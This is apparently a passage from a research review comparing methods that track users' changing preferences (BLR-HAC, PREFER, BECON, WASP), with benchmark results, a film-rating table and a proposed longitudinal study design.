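BLR-HAC uses a large network, trained on 1,000 simulated preferences, to choose the starting weights of a small model. When the person corrects the robot, the model raises the weight of the location the person chose and lowers the weight of the robot's choice. Before adapting to a new user, it placed 77% of objects correctly when there were five, 67% when there were ten and 41% when there were 25. After the random switch, its accuracy fell less than either rival's for every number of objects tested. But with 25 objects, a large network that kept retraining recovered faster. Each BLR-HAC update with 25 objects took about 1,250 arithmetic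 operations, compared with about 400 million for the large network.

*PREFER* reports the results of a planned shift in preferences as curves, and gives its main figures for users whose preferences didn't change. Over the last 20 of 100 rounds, the evidence it chose scored 0.398 for relevance, compared with 0.101 without learning, on a scale where 0 is an even spread over all aspects and 1 is the maximum. The feedback program used the same ten aspects as the learner, which makes learning easier. When GPT-5-mini supplied the feedback instead, playing five written personas, learning raised the average rating by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.049. The study's 61 human participants chose the personalised summary in 70% of comparisons. But they judged summaries for a viewing scenario the researchers gave them, and the study didn't require their preferences to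 change.

BECON receives a noisy stated preference and a stated cost limit that arrives 20 steps late. It infers both from the last few steps and blends its inference with the stated values. It earned the highest reward on all eight drifting tasks. Its lead was smallest in a building's heating and cooling system (7.08 against 7.03 per step) and largest for a humanoid robot (4.45 against 3.37). Part of this lead does not come from tracking, because BECON also beat the same methods when the preferences were fixed.

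Comparisons between versions of BECON are more informative. With a four-legged robot, it earned 7.33 per step with no history, 8.60 with four steps and 7.94 with 16. Bui and Huynh explain this trade-off with a bound on the error of the inferred preference:

error ≤ A/√L + ρ · (L + 1)/√2

L is the number of past steps used, ρ is the drift rate, and A depends on how informative each step is. A longer history reduces the first term but increases the second, because it includes more outdated evidence. The best L is proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best history is four times as long.

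Another comparison suggests caution about overriding what a person says. On a running robot with five objectives, BECON earned 5.31 per step when it used only the stated values, 6.94 when its inference could have up to a quarter of the weight, and 1.66 when its inference could have all the weight. However, this only tests how well BECON cleans up a noisy signal. BECON never infers a preference from anyone's choices, and the rewards and costs it observes don't depend on the hidden preference, so its only evidence is the noisy statement.

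WASP is the only one of the four tested on real people's behaviour over time. Xie and colleagues put the product reviews of 200 people and the research abstracts of 200 authors in date order. The system had to write each next batch after reading only the earlier ones. On a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, it scored 0.336 for reviews and 0.405 for abstracts, compared with 0.329 and 0.401 for a version that read only each person's first batch. These small gains may not come from tracking change, because the updated version had also read more of each person's writing. A fairer control would read all the earlier batches but assume that the person never changes.

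The film test isolates changes in preference much better. The first batch of ratings shows whether an invented user likes each of four genres. The second batch reverses some of these preferences, confirms others and leaves the rest out. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the user would like a new film.

| What the second batch did | Full history in the prompt | Model retrained for each user | WASP, first batch only | WASP, updated |
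|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the preference | 60% | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| Reversed it | 50% | 51% | 1% | 100% |
| Left it out | 55% | 65% | 99% | 99.7% |

The version that wasn't updated failed almost completely on reversed preferences, which its overall accuracy of 67% doesn't show. Xie and colleagues test reversed and unmentioned genres separately, so they also check for partial drift, which PEARL's test did not do.

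The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of how well WASP would track real users. WASP had trained on 96,000 episodes built in the same way, so it had in effect learned the right drift prior. Also, any rating in the four genres that contradicted the old preference reflected a real change, so the test would not have penalized a tracker for reacting too fast.

### Simulated drift and real drift

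Most of the evidence about tracking has this weakness. Researchers impose a change on a simulated user, as in these tests, or relabel real data, as in the tests of PEARL and NS-DPO. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold and how quickly it recovers after a change. They can also expose failures, since a tracker that can't follow a clean, planned switch is unlikely to follow a person. They can't show how often real preferences change, whether the changes are gradual or abrupt, or how much a tracker improves the help people get. Newman and colleagues call for studies with real people to find out whether their results hold outside simulation.

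Very few studies measure the same people's preferences more than once, and hardly any of those are relevant to assistance. Keswani and colleagues had participants repeat kidney-allocation choices, but these were moral judgements about strangers. The survey behind *HorizonBench* covered people's own preferences, but its results helped to build simulated users. Neither study gave participants an assistant that tracked their preferences, so neither can show whether tracking helps.

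A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant whose filter is either static or allows for drift, and let them use it for several months. At intervals, the researchers would ask every participant to choose between the same pairs of answers, outside their normal use of the assistant. These choices would measure each preference independently of the tracker, so the researchers could compare the tracker's estimates with them.

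Researchers would need to ask some questions twice in one sitting, because people answer inconsistently even when their preferences stay the same. If each answer matches the person's preference 80% of the time, two answers given minutes apart will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the preference has reversed between the two answers, the answers will agree only 32% of the time. Suppose answers a month apart agree 60% of the time. The share of people whose preference has changed is then (68 − 60)/(68 − 32), or about 22%, although 40% of the paired answers differ. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so researchers would have to space out or disguise the repeated questions to keep people from remembering what they chose.
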